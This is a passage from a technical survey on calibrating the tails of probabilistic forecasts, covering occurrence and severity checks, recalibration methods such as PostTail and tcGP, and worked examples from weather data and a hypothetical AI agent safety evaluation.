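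The severity forecasts are badly wrong because large outcomes come mostly from rounds where Δ₁ was unusually low but Δ₂ was ordinary. Outcomes that pass the threshold therefore go much further beyond it than the forecaster expects. If both rates come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of exceeding t is 1/(1 + t), both in reality and in the average forecast. At t = 9, where the chance is 10%, only about 16% of exceedances have an excess PIT value below 0.5, instead of half. At t = 99, where the chance is 1%, the share is about 3%, and it falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

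The misinformed forecaster would also fail a PIT check, but Shahroudi and Kull built an example that passes one. It has two equally common types of case, with forecast exceedance probabilities of 20% and 10%, and both probabilities are correct. In the 20% type, only 5% of exceedances fall in the top quarter of the predicted tail, instead of 25%. In the 10% type, 90% of exceedances fall in the upper half, instead of 50%. The threshold is at a different point on the PIT scale for each type, and Shahroudi and Kull chose errors that cancel on that scale when the types are pooled. Between 0.95 and 1, for instance, the first type has 1% of its cases and the second has 9%, which average to the correct 5%. The pooled PIT histogram is therefore flat. The excess PIT values still show the error, because 63% of all exceedances fall in the upper half of their predicted tails, instead of 50%.

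### Fixed and rising thresholds

Allen and colleagues require the combined curve to approach the diagonal only in the limit, as the threshold rises. A forecast can therefore meet their definition and still be miscalibrated at the threshold that matters. In one of the paper's examples, the forecast is exact for all outcomes above 5 and wrong below. It is perfectly calibrated in the limit, but at a threshold of 2 it puts the probability of exceeding it at about 34%, when the true value is about 20%.

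Passing the calibration checks at one threshold doesn't guarantee passing them at a higher one either. The coin-tossing forecaster passes at a threshold of −1, where every outcome is an exceedance and the errors cancel, but fails at 0.9. If the evaluators later decide to report the chance of a score above 90, they have to repeat the checks at that threshold.

Bounded scores are another reason to use a fixed threshold. Allen and colleagues prove that if outcomes have a positive probability of equalling the maximum, a continuous forecast cannot meet the severity condition as the threshold approaches that maximum. This may well happen on a harm scale from 0 to 100, where a judge could give some responses exactly 100. An evaluator can still use randomised excess PIT values at a fixed threshold of 80.

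In practice the calculations are the same, because any real sample has a highest outcome and the limit can't be reached. Allen and colleagues draw their curves at several fixed thresholds and check whether the fit improves as the threshold rises. They describe the choice of threshold as a compromise between reaching the tail and keeping enough data.

### Average calibration and calibration given the forecast

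All the checks so far pool the cases, so they test calibration only on average. For this reason, Wessel and colleagues describe uniform PIT values as a fairly weak form of calibration. Pooled tail checks have the same weakness.

Allen and colleagues give the example of a "tail unfocused" forecaster, who multiplies the true probability of every high outcome by either 1.5 or 0.5, at random. If the true chance of an exceedance is always 1%, half of the forecasts will be 1.5% and half 0.5%. The average is 1%, so the occurrence ratio is 1. Multiplying the whole tail by a constant doesn't change its shape, so the excess PIT values are uniform. The combined curve therefore lies on the diagonal, even though every individual forecast is wrong.

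Shahroudi and Kull therefore distinguish two forms of occurrence calibration. With P for the forecast exceedance probability, the weaker form requires only that exceedances are as common as forecast overall:

Pr(Y > t) = average of P.

The stronger form requires this among the cases that received each particular forecast:

Pr(Y > t, given P = p) = p.

The tail unfocused forecaster passes the weaker test but fails the stronger one. Cases with a forecast of 1.5% have an occurrence ratio of 0.67, and cases with a forecast of 0.5% have a ratio of 2. An evaluator can detect this failure by grouping cases by forecast probability and calculating the occurrence ratio in each group. For rare events, the groups should divide the range of forecasts that the forecaster issued instead of the whole range from 0 to 100%.

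Even the stronger form leaves some errors undetected. If a forecaster gives every case the same long-run distribution, all the cases fall into one group, and the forecasts are calibrated for that group. Allen and colleagues simulated a million outcomes for such a forecaster, with a risk that varied from case to case. The forecasts passed the pooled tail check, but dividing the cases into three groups by underlying risk revealed clear errors. The underlying risk is unknown in a real evaluation, so evaluators have to group cases by features they know before the run, such as whether an agent can send email.

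Safety evaluations probably need more than average calibration, because the mix of tasks can change. In the office example, if hazardous tasks rose from 5% to 20% of the total while the rates within each group stayed the same, the occurrence ratio would rise from 2.5 to about 3.2. Allen and colleagues expect average calibration to be of most interest in practice, which is reasonable for a weather station with a stable climate.

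### Evidence from rainfall and heat forecasts

The main test of these methods on real data is a case study of European rainfall by Allen and colleagues. It covers 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, with 81,548 forecasts issued one day ahead. The authors compared four types of forecast:

- the 51 simulations that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs for each day, used directly as a distribution
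- a smooth logistic distribution with the mean and standard deviation of those simulations
- a logistic distribution with parameters fitted to 20 years of past forecasts and observations
- a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, a family designed for maxima, fitted in the same way.

They set thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm of rain, which are roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past observations.

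The raw simulations were biased and too narrow, and their tail errors grew as the threshold rose. Smoothing them improved the tail but seemed to make overall calibration worse. The fitted logistic forecasts did much better than the raw simulations on the ordinary PIT check, and a forecaster who used only that check would probably have approved them. But their tails were too light, so they were badly calibrated beyond the thresholds. The GEV forecasts looked good on both the global and the tail plots, yet the logistic forecasts scored about 1% better on a standard measure of accuracy.

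The authors also tested occurrence and severity formally, with a binomial test and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the excess PIT values. At 10 and 15 mm, every method except GEV failed both tests, with p-values of zero to numerical precision. The GEV results were mixed:

| Threshold | p-value for occurrence | p-value for severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

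By these tests, the GEV forecasts have a severity error at the two lower thresholds and perhaps an occurrence error at the highest. Calling them tail calibrated, as the paper does, is therefore somewhat generous, though they were clearly the best of the four. The p-values are probably too small, because the tests assume independent cases and one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day. If 5 mm and 15 mm fell at the same percentiles in the test years, there were about 2,400 exceedances at 5 mm but only about 400 at 15 mm, so a similar error would be harder to detect at the higher threshold.

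Tail errors can also go in the other direction. Allen, Bhend and colleagues studied forecasts of daily mean temperature at 149 Swiss stations in the summers of 2014 to 2020, with about 150,000 cases for each forecast horizon. Statistical correction made the forecasts reasonably well calibrated overall. But the corrected forecasts still overestimated how often the daily mean would exceed 25°C and 27°C and how hot those days would be, though by less than the uncorrected ones. Despite good overall calibration, the tail was too light for rain and too heavy for heat. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of predicted harm from AI systems, so it seems unsafe to assume which direction the errors would take there.

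### Diagnosing the office agent

The occurrence ratio for the office agent is 50/20 = 2.5. If the forecasts were right, the chance of a count of 50 or more would be less than one in ten million. Allen and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for the ratio either by repeatedly resampling the pairs of forecasts and outcomes or with a normal approximation. Here the approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 3.2.

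For severity, the evaluators sort the 50 excess PIT values into five bins of equal width. If the severity forecasts were right, each bin would hold about 10 values. The original forecasts implied only 20 exceedances, or 4 per bin.

| Excess PIT value | Observed exceedances | Expected if severity is right | Number implied by the forecasts | Observed ÷ implied | Combined curve at top of bin (target) |
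|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 (0.2) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 (0.4) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 (0.6) |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.5 (0.8) |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 5.0 | 2.5 (1.0) |

The counts rise steadily, so unsafe outcomes were worse than forecast as well as more common. A chi-square test compares the observed counts with 10 per bin:

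(6² + 4² + 2² + 2² + 10²) / 10 = 16.0.

With 4 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.003. Allen, Bhend and colleagues caution that standard tests of uniformity aren't strictly valid here because the number of exceedances is random. But if the episodes are independent, the excess PIT values of a correct forecast are still a uniform sample given that number, so the test is a reasonable guide. It would have little power with far fewer exceedances.

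The combined curve starts on target, at 0.2, only because two errors cancel. Exceedances were 2.5 times as common as forecast, but only 8% of them fell in the lowest bin instead of 20%, and 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.2. The mildest unsafe outcomes were therefore about as common as forecast, and the most severe were five times as common. An evaluator who reported only the ratio of 2.5 would understate the problem with the worst outcomes.

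The occurrence error is mainly in the hazardous tasks, which had 38 exceedances when 10.5 were expected, a gap that chance is very unlikely to explain. The routine tasks had 12 when 9.5 were expected. A calibrated forecaster would see 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so there is no good evidence of an error in that group.

The evaluators can also condense each check into a single number to make forecasters easier to compare. Wessel and colleagues introduced a tail miscalibration measure (TMCB), the average distance between the combined curve and the diagonal. Shahroudi and Kull report it along with the same kind of average for the excess PIT values alone and for all PIT values. For the office agent, the binned counts give a TMCB of about 0.37 and an average of about 0.15 for the excess PIT values. If the forecasts are right about safe outcomes, the average for all PIT values is only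 about 0.0008. These measures pool the cases, so even a TMCB of zero would not rule out errors that cancel between groups.

The office forecasts therefore need corrections for both occurrence and severity. The data support a separate correction for each group better for occurrence than for severity. With 12 routine exceedances, five bins would average 2.4 each, too few to show whether the routine tail has the same shape as the hazardous one.

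## Recalibrating only the part of the forecast beyond the threshold

Shahroudi and Kull's method, PostTail, fits the occurrence and severity corrections separately on the calibration sample, then combines them into a new distribution for each case. It treats the forecaster as a black box, requiring only the values of F(y) or samples from which to estimate them.

### The occurrence map

For each calibration case, the evaluator computes the forecast exceedance probability p = 1 − F(t) and records whether the outcome passed the threshold. What remains is a standard problem in machine learning, the correction of a classifier's yes/no probabilities. The ideal correction is the occurrence map

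r(p) = Pr(Y > t, given a forecast of p),

which replaces each forecast with the frequency of exceedances among cases that received it.

Real forecasts take thousands of different values, so the evaluator can't simply count exceedances at each one and has to fit a curve. PostTail uses beta calibration, a method from Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*. The curve is

ln(r / (1 − r)) = c + a ln p − b ln(1 − p).

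The left side is the logarithm of the corrected odds. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes the method as a logistic regression with two inputs, ln p and ln(1 − p). The evaluator chooses the values of a, b and c that make the observed pattern of exceedances most probable. Neither a nor b may be negative, so a higher forecast never receives a lower corrected probability. When a = b = 1 and c = 0, the map leaves every forecast unchanged.

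The main alternative is isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing step function. Kull and colleagues warn that it tends to overfit small datasets, and 20,000 episodes with 50 exceedances are a small dataset for this purpose. But a three-parameter curve can take only certain shapes, and *Classifier Calibration* suggests a non-parametric method if the original forecasts are badly wrong in a complicated way.

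For rare events, p is small and ln(1 − p) is almost zero, so b hardly matters and r(p) is approximately eᶜ × pᵃ. The map then multiplies every forecast by the same factor if a = 1, and by a factor that grows with the forecast if a is above 1.

The office agent has only two forecast values, 0.05% and 1.05%, so two free parameters are enough. Setting a = b leaves two and gives Platt scaling, an older method that *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) lists as a special case of beta calibration. The best fit has a = b ≈ 1.35 and c ≈ 2.92. It matches the observed frequencies exactly, mapping 0.05% to 0.063% and 1.05% to 3.8%. The forecasts now imply 12 exceedances among routine tasks and 38 among hazardous ones, as observed.

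Because c is free, a maximum-likelihood fit always makes the total number of forecast exceedances equal the observed number in the calibration sample. The occurrence ratio there is 1 by construction, so this agreement is not evidence that the map works. Only the test set can show whether the correction holds for new cases. The fitted curve also extrapolates beyond the calibration data. It would turn a 5% forecast into about 26%, although no calibration task had a forecast above 1.05%.

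PostTail also keeps corrected probabilities a small fixed distance away from 0 and 1 to avoid numerical problems. A minimum of 0.1% would be harmless in most classification problems, but the events here are so rare that it would raise the probability for every routine task from 0.063% to 0.1%.

### The severity map

The second correction uses only the exceedances. The evaluator computes the excess PIT value for each exceedance, then finds H(u), the share of these values that are at or below u. If the severity forecasts were right, H(u) would equal u. In the office example, 30 of the 50 values are at or below 0.8, so H(0.8) = 0.6. The forecasts' 80th percentile of the tail is actually about the 60th, so the correction relabels it as the 60th.

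With few exceedances, H is a rough staircase, and following it exactly would copy its accidents. PostTail therefore blends it with the identity:

s(u) = (1 − λ) × u + λ × H(u).

The shape of the tail stays the same when λ = 0 and follows the calibration sample completely when λ = 1. Shahroudi and Kull chose λ = 0.9 by trial during development and kept it fixed in their main experiments. In the office example, s(0.8) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62, so the worst fifth of the predicted tail now receives 38% of the exceedance probability instead of 20%.

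| Part of the predicted tail | Original share of exceedances | Observed share | Corrected share | Original probability | Corrected probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest fifth | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.02% | 0.023% | 0.02% |
| Second fifth | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.128 | 0.02% | 0.032% | 0.03% |
| Third fifth | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.164 | 0.02% | 0.041% | 0.04% |
| Fourth fifth | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.236 | 0.02% | 0.059% | 0.06% |
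| Worst fifth | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02% | 0.095% | 0.10% |

The last three columns are averages over all 20,000 episodes. For the worst fifth, the corrected probability is 0.25% × 0.38 = 0.095%, nearly five times the original 0.02%. It is slightly below the observed 0.10% because the blend still gives the original shape a weight of 0.1. More data would not remove this gap as long as λ stays at 0.9.

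The staircase also creates jumps in the corrected forecasts. With 50 exceedances, each observed excess PIT value receives 0.9/50, or 1.8%, of the tail's probability, and beyond the largest observed value only the identity part of the blend adds probability. A distribution with jumps has no ordinary density, so evaluators can't use the logarithmic score, which needs one. Shahroudi and Kull mention splines and other smooth curves as substitutes for H.

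### Joining the two parts

Let p′ be the corrected exceedance probability for a case. The new distribution is

F′(y) = (1 − p′) × F(y) / F(t) for y ≤ t,

F′(y) = 1 − p′ + p′ × s((F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))) for y > t.

The first line scales the probability below the threshold by a constant factor so that it adds up to 1 − p′. The second spreads the remaining p′ over the scores above the threshold, in the proportions that the severity map gives.

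The result is always a valid distribution. Below the threshold, F′ is a positive multiple of F, so it never falls as y rises. Above the threshold, it never falls because s never falls. The two pieces meet at t, where the first equals 1 − p′ and the second does too because s(0) = 0. At the top of the scale, s reaches 1, so F′ does too.

Suppose the original forecast for one hazardous task had the values in the second row below.

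| Severity score y | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original F(y) | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.9895 | 0.9979 | 1 |
| Corrected F′(y) | 0.681 | 0.875 | 0.962 | 0.986 | 1 |

The chance of a score above 80 rises from 1.05% to 3.8%. A score of 90 is at the 80th percentile of this task's predicted tail, so the chance of exceeding it rises from 0.21% to 3.8% × 0.38 = 1.44%, almost sevenfold. The correction doesn't change the relative probabilities of safe scores, so a forecaster that was good at predicting ordinary outcomes still is. Scores of 50 or less have 91% of the probability at or below 80 both before and after the correction (0.900/0.9895 and 0.875/0.962).

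### Guarantees for ideal and fitted maps

Shahroudi and Kull prove that PostTail achieves threshold-conditional calibration if both maps are ideal, meaning that r gives the true frequency for every forecast, H is the true distribution of excess PIT values and is continuous, and λ = 1. For occurrence, they prove the stronger form, in which exceedances are as common as forecast at each issued probability. This holds because all cases with a corrected probability of, say, 2% come from original forecasts whose true frequency was 2%, so their combined frequency is also 2%. For severity, the new excess PIT value of an exceedance is H applied to the old one. The new value is uniform for the same reason that the PIT value of a correct forecast is.

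The "tail unfocused" forecaster multiplied a true risk of 1% by 1.5 or 0.5 at random. An ideal occurrence map would correct both forecasts to 1%. The beta family contains this map, with a = b = 0.

The severity guarantee is weaker, because PostTail uses one severity map for all exceedances. In Shahroudi and Kull's two-type example, the first type has a 20% exceedance probability and the second has 10%, and two-thirds of all exceedances belong to the first type. The forecasts put 25% of each type's exceedances in the worst quarter of the predicted tail, but the actual shares were 5% for the first type and 45% for the second. The pooled share is therefore about 18%, and the ideal severity map gives both types that figure. This improves the forecasts for the first type but makes them worse for the second, even though the pooled severity check is perfect.

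In practice both maps are estimates. Shahroudi and Kull prove a stability bound, under which the fitted distribution differs at every score from the one with the best available maps by no more than the sum of the errors in the occurrence and severity maps. They assume, but don't prove, that the beta curve converges at some known rate as cases accumulate. The "best available" maps are only the best the method can produce, so if the true occurrence map isn't a beta curve, or if λ stays below 1, some error will remain however large the sample.

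The bound is also on absolute differences in probability, so it is rather uninformative for rare events. For example, an error of 0.5 percentage points is small in absolute terms but twice the office agent's observed rate of unsafe outcomes.

PostTail has two further limits by design. It leaves the forecasts unchanged if the calibration sample contains no exceedance, so an unchanged forecast may mean only that there were no exceedances to learn from. Maps fitted at different thresholds can also disagree. For example, maps fitted at 80 and at 90 can give different probabilities of a score above 90 for the same task.

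### One map for the whole distribution

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) describes the standard way to recalibrate a predictive distribution. The method computes the PIT values of all held-out cases and fits one non-decreasing function R, where R(u) is the share of PIT values at or below u. It then replaces every forecast F(y) with R(F(y)). In the paper's example, only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the forecasts' 95th percentile, so the method relabels that percentile as the 80th. With enough independent data, the PIT values of the corrected forecasts become uniform.

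PostTail's severity map is the same procedure restricted to exceedances, as Shahroudi and Kull point out. The restriction matters because a global map applies the same correction at a given PIT level in every forecast, while the threshold can be at a different level in each. For hazardous office tasks, the threshold score of 80 is at PIT level 0.9895. If the forecasts for safe scores are right, about 240 of the 20,000 PIT values exceed 0.9895: the 38 hazardous exceedances, the 12 routine ones, and about 190 routine tasks with safe scores that were high for a routine task. That is 1.2% of all cases, so the global map raises the exceedance probability of a hazardous task only from 1.05% to 1.2%, compared with an observed rate of 3.8%.

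For routine tasks the threshold is at 0.9995, where the PIT values also include a few extreme exceedances from hazardous tasks. If exceedances are spread evenly within each fifth of the tail, the map raises routine forecasts from 0.05% to about 0.08%, which is too high. The average forecast becomes about 0.13%, roughly half the observed 0.25%, even though the PIT values in the calibration sample are now uniform. The global map works as Kuleshov and colleagues designed it, but the 190 safe routine tasks mask the error in the hazardous ones.

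### Refitting the shape of a Gaussian process forecast

Pion and Vazquez correct the tail through the formula of the distribution. Their method, tcGP, keeps the mean and standard deviation that a Gaussian process predicts for each input, but no longer assumes that the errors are normal. If z is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, tcGP gives z a generalised normal distribution, with density proportional to

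exp(−(|z| / α)^β).

The scale parameter α sets the distribution's width, and the shape parameter β sets how quickly its tails fall. The distribution is normal when β = 2 and has heavier tails when β is smaller.

Pion and Vazquez choose α and β by minimising one criterion that covers both occurrence and severity. Let G(u) be the share of excess PIT values at or below u, and let κ be the average forecast probability of landing beyond the threshold divided by the actual frequency. The criterion is the largest value of |G(u) − κu| for any u between 0 and 1. At u = 1 this difference is |1 − κ|, which measures only the error in occurrence. If κ = 1, the criterion is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of the excess PIT values from uniformity. It is zero only when κ = 1 and the excess PIT values are uniform. For the office agent, κ would be 20/50 = 0.4 and the criterion about 0.6.

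Each function evaluation takes a lot of resources, so tcGP predicts each evaluated point from a Gaussian process fitted to the others instead of using a separate calibration sample. Because the optimiser concentrates on promising regions, the method gives more weight to points from sparsely sampled regions. It then tries 900 random pairs of α and β and refines the best pair with a local search.

The two parameters can't change the dangerous tail without changing the safe tail equally, because the generalised normal distribution is symmetric and tcGP leaves its centre where it was. For example, a normal forecast with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 18 gives a 4.8% chance of a score above 80. If the true chance is 10%, widening the standard deviation to about 23 corrects it, but also raises the chance of a score below 20 to 10%, whether or not the data support that.

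Another obstacle to using tcGP on AI evaluations is that an agent may well get different scores when it attempts the same task twice. Pion and Vazquez assume that evaluating the same input always returns the same value, and they note that noisy problems would require new definitions of the calibration targets.

They do face a problem familiar to safety evaluators, though, because they have no observations of the outcomes they care about most, those better than the best value found so far. They therefore calibrate at a less extreme threshold and rely on the fitted shape beyond it. In their main experiments, this threshold marks off the best 5% of observed values. An evaluator who has seen no exceedances would have to do something similar with a milder level of harm.

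### Penalising tail errors during training

Wessel and colleagues intervene earlier, while the forecaster is still learning. Forecasters often learn by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast F(y) and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Wessel and colleagues minimise

average CRPS + γ × TMCB,

where TMCB is their measure of tail miscalibration and γ sets how much it counts. The two terms are on different scales, so γ has no natural value and users have to find one by experiment. A variant replaces TMCB with a CRPS that counts only the gaps at scores above the threshold.

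Wessel and colleagues compute TMCB slightly differently from Shahroudi and Kull, who multiply the occurrence ratio by H(u). Wessel and colleagues multiply it by the inverse of H, that is, by the quantiles of the excess PIT values. In the office example, the 60% quantile is 0.8, and 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0, far above the target of 0.6. With the inverse, underestimates of occurrence and severity push the curve the same way, whereas with H(u) they partly offset each other. The average gap is about 1.13 with the inverse and 0.37 with H(u), so TMCB values from the two papers are not comparable.

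In theory, the penalty does not distort the fit if the model can represent the true distribution, because the true distribution has no tail miscalibration and so incurs no penalty. If the model is wrong in some way, improving calibration in the tail can worsen it overall. Wessel and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can only mix two flawed forecasts. The first is a version of the unfocused forecaster, calibrated overall but not in the tail. The second is exactly right for high outcomes but too spread out for low ones. No weighting of the two is calibrated both overall and in the tail. Fitting the mixture to 100,000 simulated outcomes by maximum likelihood gives the first forecast a weight of 0.72, which achieves neither. Increasing the penalty on tail errors moves that weight towards 0, while penalising overall PIT errors moves it towards 1.

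Rare events also complicate training. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of cases, but TMCB is calculated from a whole sample. At the office agent's observed rate, a batch of 128 episodes would contain 0.3 exceedances on average, and most batches would have none. When Shahroudi and Kull trained networks with this penalty for comparison, they computed it on the full training set at every step.

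### Maps that vary with the case

PostTail's occurrence map uses only the forecast probability, so it makes the same correction for two kinds of task that both have a forecast of 1%, even if their true risks are 0.2% and 3%. The transport maps of Cucuzzella and colleagues can correct the two forecasts differently if some recorded feature of the task separates the two kinds.

For a case with features x, let G(u | x) be the probability that the PIT value is at most u. A calibrated forecaster has G(u | x) = u for every x. Otherwise, the corrected forecast is

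F′(y | x) = G(F(y | x) | x).

This is the global map again, but with a different map for each x. Since evaluators rarely have many calibration cases with similar features, Cucuzzella and colleagues restrict each map to a family with two parameters, the Kumaraswamy distribution:

G(u | x) = 1 − (1 − uᵃ)ᵇ.

Both parameters are positive and depend on x, and a = b = 1 means no correction. In the synthetic example, a and b were estimated around each calibration point from its 15 nearest neighbours, and a regression was then trained to predict both from the features. For tropical cyclones, a neural network learned the parameters directly from 12-hour sequences of storm and environmental data.

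The restriction lets ordinary outcomes help determine the tail, which is useful when extremes are scarce. The error from estimating a and b shrinks with more data, but the error from the family itself doesn't. Cucuzzella and colleagues show that the method can estimate the probability of far rarer events than local counting can, but only if the chosen family gives tail probabilities with small relative error.

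For the office agent, raising the hazardous exceedance probability from 1.05% to 3.8% with b alone requires b ≈ 0.72, which would also raise the chance of a score above the forecast's median from 50% to 61%. If the forecasts for safe scores were right, this would be a large new error. An ordinary fit would avoid it because the fit would depend mostly on the 962 safe hazardous episodes and very little on the 38 unsafe ones. Cucuzzella and colleagues allow extra weight on the tail, which changes the balance between the two groups but keeps the same family of maps. They also warn that a map can make forecasts worse if the calibration data lack an important feature.

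### Correcting a forecaster that cannot be retrained

Evaluators can often query the forecasting system but not alter it, so they cannot use a training penalty. The remaining methods have different requirements.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Part of the forecast that changes |
|---|---|---|
| PostTail | Forecast distributions and outcomes for held-out cases, with at least one exceedance | Size and shape of the tail; the rest only rescales |
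| Global PIT map | Forecast distributions and outcomes for held-out cases | Everything, in the same way for every case |
| tcGP | A Gaussian process and an outcome without randomness | Everything except the mean |
| Transport maps | Forecast distributions, outcomes and features for held-out cases | Everything, differently for each case |
| Tail-penalised training | Access to the training of the forecaster | The forecaster itself |

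PostTail seems the best fit when the forecaster is fixed, the danger threshold is set in advance, and the forecasts of ordinary outcomes are reasonable. This judgement is based on how the methods work, not on tests with AI systems.

The office agent meets these conditions, and PostTail can detect its largest occurrence error because routine and hazardous tasks have different forecast probabilities. The pooled severity map is harder to justify because it gives both groups the same tail shape, and 12 routine exceedances are too few to confirm that they share one. Evaluators could instead fit a severity map to the 38 hazardous exceedances alone and leave the routine tail unchanged, but they would have to make that choice before looking at the test set.

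## Tail-only against global recalibration in experiments

Three studies have compared tail-specific corrections with global ones, which target the whole distribution. Shahroudi and Kull tested PostTail on simulated forecasts and regression data, Pion and Vazquez used tcGP to guide a search for the lowest value of a function, and Wessel and colleagues trained models of wind speed. Tail-specific corrections usually reduced tail errors more than global ones did, but the gains were uneven. In all three studies, outcomes beyond the threshold were much more common than most developers would expect unsafe behaviour to be.

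### The tail error measure

Shahroudi and Kull's main measure is TMCB, the average gap between the combined curve and the diagonal, in percentage points. If the severity forecasts are right but exceedances are 35% more common than forecast, the gap grows steadily from 0 to 35 points along the curve, so the TMCB is 17.5. If exceedances are as common as forecast but three-quarters of them fall in the upper half of their predicted tails, the TMCB can also be about 17. The office agent's TMCB was about 37.

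Wessel and colleagues showed how far occurrence and severity errors can offset each other in this curve, using 100,000 outcomes from a normal distribution and a forecast with much heavier tails. The forecast overestimated both how often outcomes passed the threshold and how far they went beyond it, yet its combined curve stayed fairly close to the diagonal, so TMCB can understate miscalibration.

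### PostTail on simulated forecasts

In simulations, researchers know the true probabilities and can choose which errors to put into the forecasts. Shahroudi and Kull fitted PostTail and the global map of Kuleshov and colleagues to 2,000 calibration cases, tested them on 20,000 new cases, and repeated this ten times for each kind of error. The table gives the mean TMCB in percentage points.

| Error in the original forecasts | No correction | Global map | PostTail |
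|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence only | 70.7 | 13.1 | 2.4 |
| Severity only | 16.8 | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| Occurrence and severity | 35.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| None | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Severity errors that cancel on the PIT scale | about 5.6 | 6.48 | 3.58 |

The last row is the two-type example described earlier. Its PIT histogram is already flat, so the global map had nothing to correct and left the tail error at 6.48 points, slightly above the 5.6 implied by the example's design. PostTail reduced it to 3.58. The example shows that global recalibration can miss a tail error completely, but not how often that happens, because Shahroudi and Kull chose the errors to cancel.

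In the other rows, PostTail did far better when only occurrence was wrong, and the two methods did almost equally well when both components were wrong. When the forecasts were already right, both methods made them worse, PostTail more so. Correcting the tail without first checking for an error can therefore make accurate forecasts worse.

The uncorrected forecasts also show the weakness of TMCB. Those in the third row have the same kind of occurrence error as those in the first, plus a severity error, but their measured tail error is only half as large.

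### PostTail on eight regression datasets

The eight real datasets cover subjects such as house prices, concrete strength and power plant output. Shahroudi and Kull split each dataset at random five times and trained the same small neural network with each of three objectives: the CRPS alone, the CRPS with extra weight above the threshold, and the CRPS with a penalty on TMCB. They compared the uncorrected forecasts with globally recalibrated ones and with PostTail's. In the table below, global error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the distribution of all PIT values and a uniform one.

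| Training objective | Tail error: none | Tail error: global map | Tail error: PostTail | Global error: none | Global error: global map | Global error: PostTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 17.4 | 16.5 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| CRPS with extra tail weight | 16.6 | 16.6 | 12.9 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| CRPS with TMCB penalty | 15.0 | 16.1 | 13.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

PostTail had the lowest mean tail error for every training objective, and the global map had the lowest mean global error. For the network trained on the CRPS alone, PostTail reduced the tail error by 3.8 points, and the global map reduced it by 0.9. For the network trained with the TMCB penalty, the global map increased the tail error by 1.1 points, undoing part of the improvement from training. PostTail also had lower average errors in occurrence and severity measured separately, so its advantage doesn't come from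 errors offsetting each other in TMCB.

Better tail calibration did not always mean better forecasts overall. After training with the TMCB penalty, PostTail worsened the average CRPS by about 1.4% and a version that counts only scores above the threshold by about 2.5%. Both measures improved for the other two training objectives.

Eight datasets, five seeds and three objectives give 120 direct comparisons. PostTail had the lower tail error in 80 of them and the lower global error in 46. These are not 120 independent tests, because the five seeds reuse the same data and the three networks for each seed share a starting point. The results also differ sharply by dataset:

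| Dataset | Exceedances in the calibration sample | Comparisons in which PostTail had the lower tail error |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 3–8 | 9 of 15 |
| Boston | 7–16 | 10 of 15 |
| Energy | 11–22 | 6 of 15 |
| Concrete | 12–25 | 7 of 15 |
| Kin8nm | 130–155 | 8 of 15 |
| Naval | 148–182 | 15 of 15 |
| Power | 153–183 | 11 of 15 |
| Protein | 775–857 | 14 of 15 |

PostTail won 48 of 60 comparisons on the four datasets with at least 130 calibration exceedances, but only 32 of 60, hardly better than chance, on the four with at most 25. An evaluator of rare harm is much more likely to have few exceedances, as in the second group.

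A tail error of 13.6 points after correction is still considerable, as large as the error from exceedances being 27% more common than forecast. But some of it is probably noise in the test sets, four of which contained between 2 and 12 exceedances. Even with a perfect forecast, a handful of excess PIT values will not be evenly spread. Their average gap from a uniform distribution is roughly 31/√m percentage points for m exceedances, or 3 points for 100 exceedances and 14 points for five. Averaged over the eight test sets, perfect forecasts would show a severity error of about 8 points. The measured severity error for the CRPS-trained network fell from 14.1 to 10.7, so PostTail may have removed a larger share of the real error than of the measured error. The same noise makes it hard to tell which method was better on any of the small datasets.

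Shahroudi and Kull left out a ninth dataset, on wine quality. Its ratings take only six values, and only the rare top rating lay above the threshold. Two test sets and one calibration sample contained no wine with that rating. Leaving the dataset out was sensible for a method designed for continuous outcomes, but the results therefore don't cover coarse scores like these, which judges often give in safety evaluations.

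### Tail calibration in optimisation

Pion and Vazquez judged calibration mainly by whether it helped an optimiser find the lowest value of a known test function in few evaluations. Each run started with ten random points per dimension. The optimiser then repeatedly chose the next point by expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a point would beat the best value so far, according to the forecast. They ran every method from 100 sets of starting points for each function and measured progress by the share of the search space where the function was still lower than the best value found.

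tcGP and the global method, bcrGP, allow an unusually clean comparison of tail and global calibration, because they adjust the same two parameters of the same family of distributions and differ mainly in what they tune them for. bcrGP did not consistently improve on an uncorrected Gaussian process. tcGP generally did on the four functions in the main comparison, although another method, reGP, did best on the smoother ones. reGP lets the Gaussian process fit high values loosely so that it can fit low ones better, and does not recalibrate the forecasts. Concentrating on the relevant region therefore seems to help, whether or not the method calibrates probabilities.

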